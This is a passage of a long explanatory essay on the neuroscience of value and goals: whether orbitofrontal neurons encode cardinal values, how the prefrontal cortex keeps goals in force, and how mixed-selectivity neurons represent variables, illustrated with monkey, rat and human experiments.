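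Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean a single number for the worth of a particular thing, in a common currency. The number must also be cardinal, meaning that an option has it regardless of what else is on offer. If juice is worth 5 to Amelia when the alternative is water, it should still be worth 5 when the alternative is wine. Economists can use such numbers without supposing that anyone's brain contains them. Milton Friedman compared people making economic decisions to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he had worked out the geometry. Hayden and Niv argue that neuroeconomists have mostly assumed that the brain does contain these numbers.

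Many choices don't seem to require computing values. Someone offered an orange or a car will take the orange if she is desperately thirsty and the car if she has somewhere to go, without working out what either is worth. People can use shortcuts for harder choices too. Someone looking for an apartment could take the cheapest, and consider size only if two cost about the same, instead of scoring each one on price, size and neighborhood and adding up the scores. A rule of this kind, called the priority heuristic, reproduces many known oddities in how people choose between gambles. In experiments where people uncover information piece by piece, they also tend to look up one feature for all the options before going on to the next.

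### Signals that merely go along with value

A brain that chose by shortcuts would still contain signals that correlate with value. Hayden and Niv compare such a brain to a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site. Sites differ in about 20 features that matter to bees, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout assesses three or four of these features, badly, and signals how good the site seemed. The sites then compete for supporters, and the more supporters a site has, the faster it gains new ones. A scout's signal correlates weakly with the site's value, but no bee computes that value, and the choice depends mostly on how support grows.

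A better option also affects an animal's attention, arousal and movement, and careful experiments control for some of these effects. A harder problem is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with the inferred value. Experimenters can make people choose a snack more often by directing their attention to it. This shouldn't change what the snack is worth, but activity in the OFC changes along with the preference. That is a problem for an economist who wants to separate worth from preference. It matters less for desire, because someone who chooses the snack more often afterward may have come to want it more.

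Different ways of measuring value also give different results. Amelia might choose one lottery ticket over another and then name a higher price for the one she turned down. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded from such mismatches that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than looking them up. On this view, Amelia might have no fixed value for juice until she has to choose, and the value might depend on how the choice is presented.

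Some neurons seem to depend on the alternatives in this way. Wolfram Schultz's *OFC reward preference* describes a cell from an experiment that he and Léon Tremblay published in 1999. When a monkey could get apple or cereal, it preferred apple, and the cell responded more to apple. When it could get apple or a raisin, it preferred the raisin, and the cell responded to the raisin and no longer to apple. Hayden and Niv think such a cell encodes a relative preference, which results from a comparison and so can't be an input to it. But offer value cells often switch to the new favorite when the options change, so Schultz's cell could have encoded a value within each block of trials.

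Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If OFC neurons encode value, two pictures that each promise 0.1 milliliters of juice should together evoke the same response as one picture that promises 0.2. If the neurons encode which picture is on the screen, or which of a few familiar rewards is coming, there is no reason for the responses to match. The combination has to be new to the monkey, since a familiar pair could acquire its own code. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test. The experiments in which OFC neurons responded alike to equally good bundles of two juices come close, but the monkeys had to choose between such bundles many times for their preferences to be measured, so the combinations were hardly new.

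### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

If the brain doesn't store values, it needs some other way to learn which actions pay. Hayden and Niv suggest that it learns a policy directly. Their main example is a method from reinforcement learning called the actor-critic model. The critic learns *V*, the reward to expect in a situation, averaged over whatever the animal does there. The actor stores a tendency *w* toward each action. In a simple version, when an action brings reward *r*, the tendency toward it changes by

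Δ*w* = *α*(*r* − *V*)

with *α* again the learning rate. An action that turns out better than expected becomes more likely, and one that turns out worse becomes less likely.

Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that tries them equally often will come to expect 2.25 drops. The error is then −1.25 for the first action, −0.25 for the second and +0.75 for the other two, so the animal drifts toward the last two. As it does, *V* rises toward 3, the errors for those actions shrink to zero, and learning stops. By then chance will usually have favored one of the two, so the final tendencies may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal now gets as much juice as it can, but nobody could recover the values from these tendencies, because the first and fourth actions both have a tendency of 0 even though the fourth brings three times as much juice. The critic doesn't store the value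 of each action either, only one number for the whole situation.

Hayden and Niv cite two experiments in which people seemed to learn this way. In a 2011 study by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Their choices and brain activity suggested that they adjusted the two options in opposite directions, as they would if they were learning a preference for one over the other rather than a separate value for each.

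The other result is more surprising. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, had people learn which of two rewarding options was better and which of two punishing options was less bad. When people later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. Suppose one rewarding option wins $1 on 75 percent of tries and the other on 25 percent, and the punishing options lose $1 at the same two rates. The worse rewarding option is then worth 25 cents a try, and the better punishing option is worth minus 25 cents. Someone who had stored these values would not pick the punishing option, but someone who had learned only to choose it and to avoid the rewarding one might.

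But values measured against the average for each pair would lead to the same mistake. The rewarding options average 50 cents, so the worse one scores −25. The punishing options average −50 cents, so the better one scores +25. These scores don't meet Hayden and Niv's definition, because they depend on the alternatives, but they are still quantities stored for each option. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a single fixed scale, but weaker evidence against values of every kind.

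Policy learning still needs a common scale for rewards. If the rewards are of different kinds, the system has to convert them into *r* before it can compute an error, and Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency in this sense. A brain that learned policies might therefore contain value signals that it used only for learning, which is how Miller and colleagues interpret the value signals in rat OFC.

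A policy that changes only by trial and error also can't explain why monkeys switch foods as soon as they have eaten their fill of one. Hayden and Niv allow for such cases, since they think the brain can calculate values when it needs to. This view fits the finding that rats need their lateral OFC for new or changed choices but not for practiced ones.

### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

The brain might also compare options one feature at a time, as Amelia could with the apartments, without computing a total value for any of them. Perkins and Rich tested whether the OFC does this. Two macaques chose between two drinks, each shown as a pair of colored bars. One bar stood for the drink's sweetness and the other for the probability of getting it, with five levels of each. The monkeys could look at the bars in any order before choosing.

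The monkeys took both features into account, and a model that added them predicted their choices better than one that multiplied them. If *S* is a drink's sweetness, *P* its probability, and *w*S and *w*P the importance of each to the monkey, then drink A has the higher total when

*w*S(*S*A − *S*B) + *w*P(*P*A − *P*B) > 0

The two methods are hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same choice. Suppose both features matter equally, and drink A scores 4 for sweetness and 2 for probability, while drink B scores 2 for sweetness and 5 for probability. A monkey that adds up each drink's scores gets 6 for A and 7 for B, so it chooses B. A monkey that compares the drinks one feature at a time finds A ahead by 2 on sweetness and B ahead by 3 on probability. That puts B ahead by 1 overall, so this monkey also chooses B.

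Perkins and Rich used the colors of the bars to tell the two methods apart. A taller bar meant more in some colors and less in others. A monkey that totals each drink should have trouble when the two bars for one drink follow different rules, while a monkey that compares sweetness with sweetness should have trouble when the two sweetness bars follow different rules. On trials where one drink was better in both respects, the monkeys made more mistakes only when bars for the same quality followed different rules. They also shifted their gaze more often between those bars than between the two bars for one drink.

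The team recorded 322 OFC neurons. At any given time, only about 10 percent encoded both features of the chosen drink in the same direction, as a cell encoding the drink's total value should. Almost none did so for the rejected drink, although comparing total values would require a total for each drink. Between 20 and 30 percent encoded a single feature. Early in the trial, many cells tracked the better or worse of the two sweetnesses or probabilities. About half a second later, most tracked the features of the drink the monkey would choose.

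The researchers found signs of a comparison only when they took into account where the monkey was looking. About 200 milliseconds after it looked at a bar, OFC neurons tended to fire faster the better the feature represented by that bar was, and more slowly the better the same feature was in the other drink. The pattern reversed when the monkey looked at the other drink's matching bar. Working out which drink the activity favored would therefore require information about where the monkey was looking. The effect was modest, and no more than about 10 percent of the neurons significantly encoded any one feature in this way at a time.

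Perkins and Rich conclude that the OFC compares features rather than total values. That may hold only for choices like these, where the options have the same features and the animal sees them separately. They leave open whether total values are needed to choose between options like apple juice and grape juice, which differ in flavor and so have no obvious scale from less to more. They also note that the evidence for comparisons of total value is stronger in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). In an earlier study that revealed features one at a time, OFC activity did seem to combine two features of the same option if the monkey saw those two first.

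Comparing features also doesn't explain how the monkey weighs sweetness against probability when one drink is sweeter and the other is more likely to be delivered. The brain might add the two differences, in which case it would use a common scale, but for the differences rather than the drinks. Or each difference might push separately toward one response until one response is triggered, in which case nothing in the brain would represent how much the monkey wanted either drink overall.

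### A map of the task

Other researchers think the OFC mainly represents the state of the task, meaning everything that matters to the current decision, including things the animal can't see. Suppose a monkey has learned that picture A brings juice and picture B doesn't, and the experimenter then reverses the rule. If the monkey represents "reversed" as a separate state, it can switch quickly between two sets of expectations instead of relearning them after each reversal.

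In *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016) looked for such states in 27 people. Each picture showed a face laid over a house, and the participants judged whether one of the two was young or old. They kept judging the same category until its age changed, then switched to the other on the next picture. They therefore had to keep track of the current category and the previous picture's category and age. Together with the current picture's age, these make four features with two values each, or 16 states.

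A computer program identified the correct state from scans of the OFC 12.2 percent of the time, against 6.25 percent by chance. Its accuracy averaged 11 percent over the five trials before a participant made a mistake and fell to 4.2 percent on the trial with the mistake. Every correct answer earned one cent, so differences in reward can hardly explain the result. Schuck and colleagues don't deny that the OFC carries value signals, but they suggest that expected reward is often part of the state. That would explain why value is so prominent in experiments where all that matters to the animal is how much juice it will get.

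Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe similar evidence from rats. In one experiment, two sequences of odors alternated, and part of each sequence had the same odors and rewards as the other. OFC neurons still distinguished the sequences during that part. Zhou and colleagues regard value as one of the predictions the brain can derive from a model of the task. They think the OFC is needed for choices only when the animal must work out value from that model.

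The evidence against this view is also substantial. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex represent task states too. Barack describes experiments by Mark Baxter and his colleagues in which monkeys had to choose from one group of images four times in a row to earn a reward, and then choose once from another group for the next reward. Nothing on the screen indicated which strategy applied. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones, so they must have kept track of the hidden state with another part of the brain.

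In *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, Elston and Wallis (2025) report a result that is awkward for both sides. They showed two monkeys a cue for one of two states, then a choice of pictures whose rewards depended on the state. A lollipop picture, for example, might bring four drops of juice in state A and one in state B, while a postbox picture brought the reverse. Neurons in the hippocampus encoded the state when the cue appeared, but OFC neurons mostly did not until the pictures came up. If the OFC's main function were to represent the state, it should have done so when the cue appeared.

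The OFC did encode the pictures' values, but many of its neurons encoded value in only one of the states. Elston and Wallis treated the activity of all the cells as a point in a space with many dimensions and found the direction in which the point moved as value increased. The directions for the two states were about 77 degrees apart in the OFC, compared with 34 degrees in the hippocampus. A linear readout aligned with the value signal in state A would register only about a fifth as much change in state B, since the cosine of 77 degrees is 0.22. The OFC's value code therefore clearly fails the test of generality, even though the order of the values was the same in both states.

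The monkeys that chose among changing pairs of juices had shown no such difference. Elston and Wallis think this is because those experiments never gave one picture two conflicting values. The OFC may use the same value code in different settings unless the same thing is good in one and bad in another, as a glass of wine might be good for Amelia at dinner but bad before a long drive.

### Wanting this and not that

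An expected reward has an identity as well as a value. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* (Kahnt, 2022) points out that someone may want two different meals, such as mushroom pizza and spicy spaghetti, equally. Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues, in *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, found that human OFC responses reflected which food a picture predicted, even when the foods were matched in value. *Wanting this, not that* (Charbonneau and Rich, 2026) describes a child who sees the sign of a favorite burger restaurant and hears that there is food at home. The meal at home may be just as good, but it isn't what the child now wants.

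Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, tested whether such expectations affect what people choose. Thirty hungry people learned that two abstract symbols predicted one pleasant food odor, such as orange, and two others predicted another, such as popcorn. The researchers picked two odors that each person found about equally pleasant. The participants also learned to find the odors in a game by choosing which of two planets to search. On a later day, two of the symbols appeared before each choice.

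When both symbols predicted orange, people chose orange planets more often than chance. Before they chose, activity in part of the left lateral OFC resembled the pattern that symbols for orange had evoked on the first day. When the symbols predicted different odors, people tended to choose the odor whose pattern was stronger. Differences in how pleasant they found the odors did not explain this. The look of the symbols did not explain it either, since a pattern learned from one symbol for orange also worked for the other.

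The link to choice is less secure than the finding that the region distinguishes the odors. When the researchers selected the region for each participant without using that participant's data, one version of the analysis was still significant (*p* = 0.038), but the main version just missed significance (*p* = 0.054). The experiment measured brain activity but didn't change it, so it doesn't establish Charbonneau and Rich's claim that these representations actively shape preferences. A strong expectation of orange might have led people to choose orange, or whatever inclined them toward orange might have caused both the expectation and the choice.

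### What a value code still explains

Defenders of the value theory can accept that OFC neurons encode identities and task states, since the monkey recordings always included cells that followed the chosen juice regardless of its amount. But a code for identity alone would not explain why offer value cells respond more to three drops of a juice than to one, or why their responses change with the monkey's attitude to risk. Nor would it predict that electrical stimulation shifts choices toward the juice with the wider range of values. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis acknowledges on its web page that value signals could serve learning, attention or emotion, and presents the stimulation results as the evidence that they also cause choices.

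Those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the OFC encodes only which option is better. But they don't show that monkeys use one cardinal scale for everything they want, which is the claim Hayden and Niv dispute. Some researchers now combine the theories. Barack cites a proposal by Eric Knudsen and Joni Wallis that the OFC sets and updates the values of task states that other areas represent. This would fit both the state-dependent values and the finding that monkeys without an OFC kept track of states.

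If the OFC mainly encodes expected outcomes, it could still explicitly represent a desire, and in one respect an outcome code does this better than a value. The number 5 on a common scale doesn't specify what is worth 5. Amelia wants juice, so the state that realizes her desire has to relate to juice, and a pattern for the taste of oranges does. The patterns in Witkowski and colleagues' experiment also do fairly well on the four tests. The two odors had different patterns, a simple comparison could tell them apart, and the same patterns reappeared on another day with a different symbol. For the remaining test, whether the brain uses the patterns, the evidence is correlational.

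But a pattern that represents an outcome could reflect either an expectation or a desire. Amelia can expect the smell of the dentist's office without wanting it. Witkowski and colleagues used only pleasant odors, so a stronger expectation and a stronger desire would have led to the same choice. An experiment that included one unpleasant odor could distinguish them. If a stronger pattern for that odor made people avoid it, the pattern would represent the expected odor, and something else would determine whether people wanted it.

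That something might be the connection between the expectation and action. In the same experiment, a stronger expectation in the OFC went with a stronger signal for the matching action in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, but only on trials when the nucleus accumbens was more active. If human desires generally work this way, the brain explicitly represents what a person wants, while the wanting is distributed across systems. An offer value cell for apple juice comes closer to combining the two, since its firing depends on both which juice is offered and how much the monkey wants it, at least until the experimenter changes the juices.

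## How does the prefrontal cortex keep a goal in force?

Suppose Amelia takes her dentist's advice and decides to drink water at breakfast. Years of practice have made reaching for juice the stronger response, and the juice is still on the table, so something has to favor the weaker response until she has poured the water. Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, propose that the prefrontal cortex does this by maintaining a pattern of activity that represents the goal. In their theory of guided activation, pathways compete to control behavior, and the one with the most support wins. The prefrontal pattern adds support to the pathway that suits the goal.

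Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railroad switch operator, who matters only when two trains need the same stretch of track. In their theory, it doesn't carry out the response itself. They give the example of someone used to looking left before crossing a street who is now in England. She can look right as long as prefrontal activity keeps her location in mind. If that activity fades, she will probably look left again. If she stays long enough, looking right becomes automatic and no longer needs prefrontal support.

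### Naming the ink

The standard test of this ability is the Stroop task, in which people see a color word and name the color of its ink. They are slower to say "red" when the word GREEN appears in red ink than when a row of Xs does. When they read the word instead, the ink color makes no difference. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, explained this difference with a small neural network that had one pathway for words and a weaker one for colors.

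A simplified version shows how the bias works. Each pathway has a middle unit, whose activity *m* depends on the signal from the stimulus, *s*, and the bias from the goal, *c*:

*m* = 1/(1 + exp(4 − *s* − *c*))

Without any bias, the unit responds only weakly. Suppose *s* is 2 for the ink and 3 for the word, because people have had more practice at reading. The ink's unit then supports "red" with a strength of *m*, and the word's unit supports "green" with a strength of 2*m*. A goal at full strength adds a bias of 4 to one pathway. For the word GREEN in red ink, this gives:

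| Goal | Support for "red" | Support for "green" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.54 | "green" |
| Name the ink, half strength | 0.50 | 0.54 | "green" |
| Name the ink, full strength | 0.88 | 0.54 | "red" |
| Read the word | 0.12 | 1.91 | "green" |

At full strength, the goal of naming the ink color lets the weaker pathway win, but the word still competes, so people respond slowly. When the goal is to read the word, the ink color barely competes. The goal doesn't contain the answer, since the same bias would help someone say "blue" to blue ink. It also doesn't suppress the word directly. Miller and Cohen argue that the apparent inhibition is just the result of the favored pathway winning.

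How much help a response needs depends on how strong the competing responses are. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call certain shapes by the names of colors. After a day of practice, the color of the ink interfered with naming the shape, but the shape didn't interfere with naming the ink. After 20 days, the interference was reversed. Naming the ink had gone from the dominant response to the weaker one, although the task was the same.

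### Telling a goal from a cue or a movement

A neuron that fires while a monkey prepares to act might reflect a goal, the cue the monkey just saw, or the movement it is about to make. In an experiment by White and Wise that Miller and Cohen describe, one of four patterns appeared at one of four places on a screen to show a monkey where to look for a target. Under one rule, the target would appear in the same place as the pattern. Under the other, each pattern stood for a particular place, wherever the pattern appeared. The cues and responses were the same under both rules, so a consistent difference in firing had to come from the rule. *Neurocomputational Models of Task Representation* (Freund and Braver, 2023) reports that between a third and a half of the task-related neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex fired more under one rule than the other.

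A goal is a result to bring about, rather than a rule for how to respond. To look for representations of goals, Saito and colleagues (*Representation of Immediate and Final Behavioral Goals in the Monkey Prefrontal Cortex*, 2005) had monkeys steer a cursor through an on-screen maze. A red square showed the final goal for one second, then disappeared. During a delay of about two seconds, part of the maze could become blocked, and the monkey had to work out a first step. It then moved the cursor one step at a time, usually reaching the goal in three, and received juice.

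The monkeys moved the cursor by twisting their forearms. Every 48 trials, the researchers changed which twist moved it in which direction, so the same step on the screen required different movements at different times. Some neurons reflected the final goal and others the first step, which the researchers called the immediate goal. Neither kind reflected the arm movements.

In *Increased Firing Irregularity as an Emergent Property of Neural-State Transition*, Sakamoto, Katori and colleagues (2013) recorded 887 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the same task. Of these, 259 were selective for the final goal but not the immediate one, and as a group they stayed about equally selective throughout the preparation. Another 148 switched from being selective for the final goal to being selective for the immediate one. One of them fired most when the final goal was at the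 top right, and later fired most when the monkey planned to move the cursor up first.

The evidence is stronger for the immediate goal. The final goal was always where the red square had been, so a neuron selective for it might only have been storing the square's location. Nothing on the screen marked the first step, so the monkey had to generate that goal itself. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a related maze experiment in which separate groups of prefrontal neurons represented the first, second and third steps before the monkey moved. Activity in the primary motor cortex mainly reflected the arm movements.

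The neurons that switched do poorly on the test of generality. A readout fitted to them early in the delay would recover the final goal, but a second later it would decode the first step as the final goal. The neurons with steady selectivity would not cause this problem. The cause of the switch is unknown. Sakamoto, Mushiake and colleagues (2008), in *Discharge Synchrony during the Transition of Behavioral Goal Representations*, found that pairs of neurons fired in closer synchrony around the time of the change, but only 45 of the 425 pairs they examined were clearly synchronized.

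None of these recordings shows that the activity guides behavior. An experiment by Tomita and colleagues, which Miller and Cohen describe, gives some evidence that prefrontal signals affect other areas. Monkeys saw a picture and had to recall another that went with it. The researchers had cut the fibers linking the visual areas of the two hemispheres, so visual neurons on one side could not receive the cue directly. After a delay, those neurons still came to reflect the picture the monkey was recalling. Once the researchers also cut the link between the two prefrontal cortices, this activity disappeared and the monkeys did badly. The prefrontal cortex was therefore helping to recall a particular memory, although a picture is much simpler than a goal.

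Freund and Braver describe a brain-scanning study of people doing the Stroop task. The lateral prefrontal cortex encoded the correct response more strongly than the distracting one, and the strength of this encoding predicted how quickly people overcame the conflict. This supports a role in control, but a region that only switched activity between pathways elsewhere would not need to encode the response. *The dimensionality of neural representations for control* (Badre, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) contrasts guided activation with theories in which the prefrontal cortex is part of the route from stimulus to response and combines goals, stimuli and responses in one code. The goal might then be harder to separate from everything else the neurons encode.

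### Knowing the instruction and not following it

People with frontal damage often have trouble with the Stroop task, especially when the instructions change frequently. When they must sort cards by color, shape or number, they learn the first rule without much difficulty but don't adapt when it changes without warning. Miller and Cohen also mention a patient who stirred a cup of coffee and then added the cream. The patient could perform each action but didn't keep them in an order that served the purpose.

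Such failures can occur even when patients remember what to do, as John Duncan and his colleagues reported in 1996. People watched pairs of letters and digits appear side by side in quick succession, and read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, they saw either a plus sign, which meant to read next from the right, or a minus sign, which meant to read from the left. Some people with frontal damage ignored the sign and kept reading from the same side, although they could correctly explain afterward what it meant. Duncan called this goal neglect. Some healthy people did the same, mostly those with low scores on tests of general intelligence.

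Guided activation offers an explanation. In the Stroop example, a goal at half strength makes the network behave exactly as if it had no goal, although the goal signal is still there. A patient's memory of the instruction could likewise be strong enough to tell the experimenter what it was but too weak to bias processing toward the task. Alternatively, the brain might store what the person can say separately from what controls the task. Duncan's later work suggests that the difficulty arises partly in setting up the task. People neglected a rule more often when the full instructions were more complicated, even if the extra rules didn't apply at the time.

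Goal neglect therefore shows that people can report a goal without using it. If Amelia says she means to drink water and then pours juice, she may have been sincere. But a scan that detected "water" in her brain would not show that the detected state influenced her hand.

### What happens between moments of use

Miller and Cohen assumed that neurons keep a goal in force by continuing to fire. Researchers had known since 1971 that some prefrontal neurons fire throughout a delay between a cue and a response. Miller and his colleagues later showed that this activity could continue despite distraction. Monkeys saw a picture, then a series of others, and had to release a lever when the first one returned. They had to ignore other repetitions, so in the series A, B, B, C, A they should respond only to the final A. Prefrontal neurons kept up activity specific to A while the other pictures appeared,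 but neurons in the visual cortex did not.

Such recordings usually average many trials, which can make brief bursts look like steady firing. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for a fifth of the delay and is silent for the rest, with the bursts at different moments on each trial. Averaged across trials, its activity looks like a steady 10 spikes a second. Mikael Lundqvist, Miller and their colleagues reported in 2016 that activity in the monkey prefrontal cortex during a memory task came in short bursts. Defenders of sustained firing, including Christos Constantinidis, reply that many neurons do fire persistently, and that a population can carry information continuously even if its neurons fire at different times.

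A more radical proposal is that a memory can last briefly with hardly any firing. In a model that Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks published in 2008, a burst of firing leaves extra calcium in the neurons' endings, which strengthens their connections to other neurons for about a second. During that time, even an unspecific input can bring back the original pattern. In 2017, Michael Wolff, Mark Stokes and their colleagues looked for a similar effect in people. They flashed an unrelated image while participants were remembering a pattern, and recorded the brain's electrical response from the scalp. The researchers could tell from the response what the person was remembering, even when they couldn't tell from the activity just before the flash. That fits a memory stored in temporary connection strengths, but the flash may also have amplified activity too weak to detect from outside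 the skull.

These mechanisms have different consequences for whether a goal is explicitly represented:

| How the brain keeps the goal | Is it readable? | Is it separable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained firing | At any moment, if a weighted sum of firing rates distinguishes the goals | Yes, if each goal has a pattern that can change without the others |
| Intermittent bursts | Only during the bursts, unless different cells take turns | Possibly by time, since two goals could use the same cells at different moments |
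| Temporary connection strengths | Not from firing until some input reactivates the pattern | Uncertain, because several goals may alter overlapping connections |

A goal that is unreadable for half a second may still be readable when it is needed. When Amelia reaches toward the table, the sight of the two glasses could reactivate the goal. A readability test that required the goal to be available at every moment would rule out a mechanism that works. But if temporary connection strengths hold the goal, an experimenter who recorded only firing rates might conclude that there was no goal.

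Elston and Wallis's 2025 recordings show how this could happen. Their monkeys saw a cue for one of two states and then chose between pictures. Before the pictures appeared, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) carried information about the state in the timing of their spikes but almost none in their firing rates. Of 113 neurons whose rates distinguished the states only once the pictures appeared, 56 had already been firing in step with a rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles a second. They followed it more closely when the cue was for the state that they would later favor. But neurons in the hippocampus were encoding the state in their firing rates at the same time, so the OFC may not have been storing it.

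The maze recordings are hard to fit into any one theory. The neurons that represented the final goal stayed selective for it through the delay, as the sustained-firing theory predicts, but their spikes became more irregular and stayed that way. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that a network in a stable state should fire more regularly, and suggest that the prefrontal cortex holds a goal in a slightly unstable state so that it can update the goal quickly.

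*Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex* reports an experiment in which rats had to remember a location through distractions and a delay, then reach it from different starting points and by different routes. Remembering a single turn or path was not enough, so the rats had to remember the goal itself. The researchers found none of the expected signs of the current goal in the rates, order or timing of prefrontal firing, or in how the neurons varied together. The rats may have held the goal in another area or in temporary changes to the strength of connections between neurons. Rats may also have no close counterpart to the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys and people. Still, earlier tasks in which an animal could prepare a particular turn may have made goal signals in rodents look more common than they are.

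### Choosing what you like least

Goals also affect the value signals that many researchers take as the best evidence of desire. In most experiments on value, people choose the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that best fits the instructions. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by asking people to choose the item they liked most in some blocks and the item they liked least in others. Two groups of 30 people first rated consumer goods one at a time, then chose from sets of four.

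Previous studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, perhaps because the prospect of reward energizes them. This study found the same effect when people were choosing the best item, but when they were choosing the worst, good options slowed them down by about the same amount. The pattern held in another experiment in which people received one of the products.

The second group made its choices in a scanner. Suppose the four items are worth 8, 5, 4 and 3 to someone, and she correctly picks the 3 as the worst. The others average about 5.7, so her choice is worth about 2.7 less. The brain's value network includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the ventral striatum. Its activity should be low if it follows how rewarding the chosen item is compared with the rest, but high if it follows how well the item fits her goal, because on that scale the 3 is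 ahead by about 2.7. The activity followed the fit with the goal, and Frömer and colleagues found no sign that it also followed the relative reward.

A high signal in these areas therefore doesn't show that someone wants the item she is choosing. The signal might reflect her success at the task, or her confidence in the answer, since a larger gap also makes the choice easier. But the network was also more active when the four items were more rewarding overall, whichever one she was told to pick. Its activity thus depended partly on what people liked and partly on what they were trying to do.

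This complicates the human evidence for a value code more than the evidence from monkeys. Nobody told the monkeys which juice to choose, and the offer value cells in their OFC responded to a juice even when the monkeys then rejected it. Activity that compares the chosen option with the others is more open to reinterpretation. Researchers could settle the matter in monkeys by training them to point to the worse of two juices and seeing whether the offer value cells reverse their responses.

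Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield argued in 2019 that value may depend on goals in a deeper way. On their account, an outcome is valuable to the extent that it brings an animal closer to a state it is aiming for. If *g* is the desired state, *x* the present one and *x*′ the one that would result from an action, the simplest version is

value = |*g* − *x*| − |*g* − *x*′|

Suppose Amelia wants to save $600 for her daughter's tutor and has $500. Another $100 has a value of 100 because it brings her that much closer to her goal. Once she has $600, the formula gives the next $100 a value of −100, because it would take her past the target. Defining the goal as "at least $600" avoids this, since any larger sum then counts as reaching it and the extra money adds nothing. The same scheme explains why water loses its value when thirst is gone. On this account, the goal is more basic than the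 value, so an experimenter who found only value signals would have found something the brain calculates from a desire, but not necessarily the desire itself. The account doesn't explain how the brain stores *g*, or how it weighs one goal against another without some common scale.

### Whose goal is it?

A participant who is asked to name the color of ink adopts the experimenter's goal because it serves another desire, which may be to help, to be paid or to do well. Likewise, the square in the maze was a means to juice, and the monkeys presumably had no other interest in it. A prefrontal signal for "name the ink" or "top right" is therefore closer to an intention than to a desire, since it appears after the participant or monkey has decided what to do.

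A few experiments come closer to the animal's own wants. In *Contributions of orbitofrontal and lateral prefrontal cortices to economic choice*, monkeys chose between juices before they could know which eye movement would get them their choice. Neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex encoded the chosen juice first and the movement later. The monkey had picked this goal itself, although the signal still followed the choice. Mochizuki and Funahashi, in *Prefrontal spatial working memory network predicts animal's decision-making*, let monkeys choose freely where to look and found that prefrontal activity before the cue may influence the decision. That activity came early enough to be a cause, but it reflected only a slight bias toward one side of a screen, which is hardly a desire.

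This research is also limited in timescale. Freund and Braver note that it mostly concerns control over several seconds, not minutes or hours. The monkeys in the maze held a goal for about three seconds before they began to move. Amelia has wanted her daughter to finish school for years, and no burst or calcium trace lasts that long. The prefrontal signals could still explain how that standing desire takes control when she turns off the television one evening to check the homework.

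## Where is a goal or a value if each neuron responds to many things?

When a monkey performs a demanding task, about 40 percent of neurons sampled at random from its prefrontal cortex take part. Fusi and colleagues point out that if each of these neurons served only one task, the monkey could learn just two or three such tasks before running out of prefrontal neurons. Many of the neurons seem instead to respond to several things, and this mixed selectivity makes it hard to find a goal in the brain. A cell that fires for a goal at the top right of a maze, but also for a certain cue and a certain movement, doesn't stand for the goal. If most cells are like this, it may look as if nothing in the brain stands for the goal.

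Whether that follows depends on how the cells mix their variables. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls the mixing linear if a cell's firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables, and nonlinear otherwise.

### Adding and subtracting two neurons

Suppose a monkey sees a symbol for juice worth *v*, either on the left (*s* = 1) or on the right (*s* = −1), and two neurons fire at these rates:

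*f*₁ = 10 + 2*v* + 3*s*

*f*₂ = 10 + 2*v* − 3*s*

As with the two neurons that together encoded the values of the juice and the water, neither firing rate alone is enough to determine the value or the side. But the sum of the two rates is 20 + 4*v*, which depends only on value, and their difference is 6*s*, which depends only on side.

Plotting one neuron's firing rate against the other's shows why this works. Each situation is a point on the graph. Raising the value moves the point along one diagonal, and switching sides moves it along the other. Value therefore has its own direction on the graph, even though neither neuron responds only to value. Researchers call the arrangement of these points the geometry of the population's activity. In this example, the value direction is the same whichever side the juice is on, so a readout fitted with the juice on the left also works with the juice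 on the right.

### When no straight line will do

Some choices need more than linear mixing. In Elston and Wallis's experiment, the lollipop picture brought more juice under one rule, and the postbox picture brought more under the other. Suppose one neuron's activity, *r*, is 0 or 1 depending on the rule, and another's, *c*, is 0 or 1 depending on the picture. The four combinations are the corners of a square, and the two that bring more juice (lollipop under rule 0, postbox under rule 1) are at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the other two. The same problem arose with the two neurons that signaled a desire for juice only when exactly one of them was active.

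A third neuron that fires only for the postbox under rule 1 solves the problem. Its activity is the product *rc*, and the picture is good whenever

*r* + *c* − 2*rc* < ½

The left side is 0 for both good combinations and 1 for both bad ones. On the graph, the third neuron adds a third axis and lifts one corner of the square off the page, so a flat sheet can pass between the good pair and the bad pair. The dimensionality of the activity, the smallest number of axes needed to locate all the points, has risen from two to three. A linear readout can now sort the four combinations into any two groups.

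### Remembering two objects

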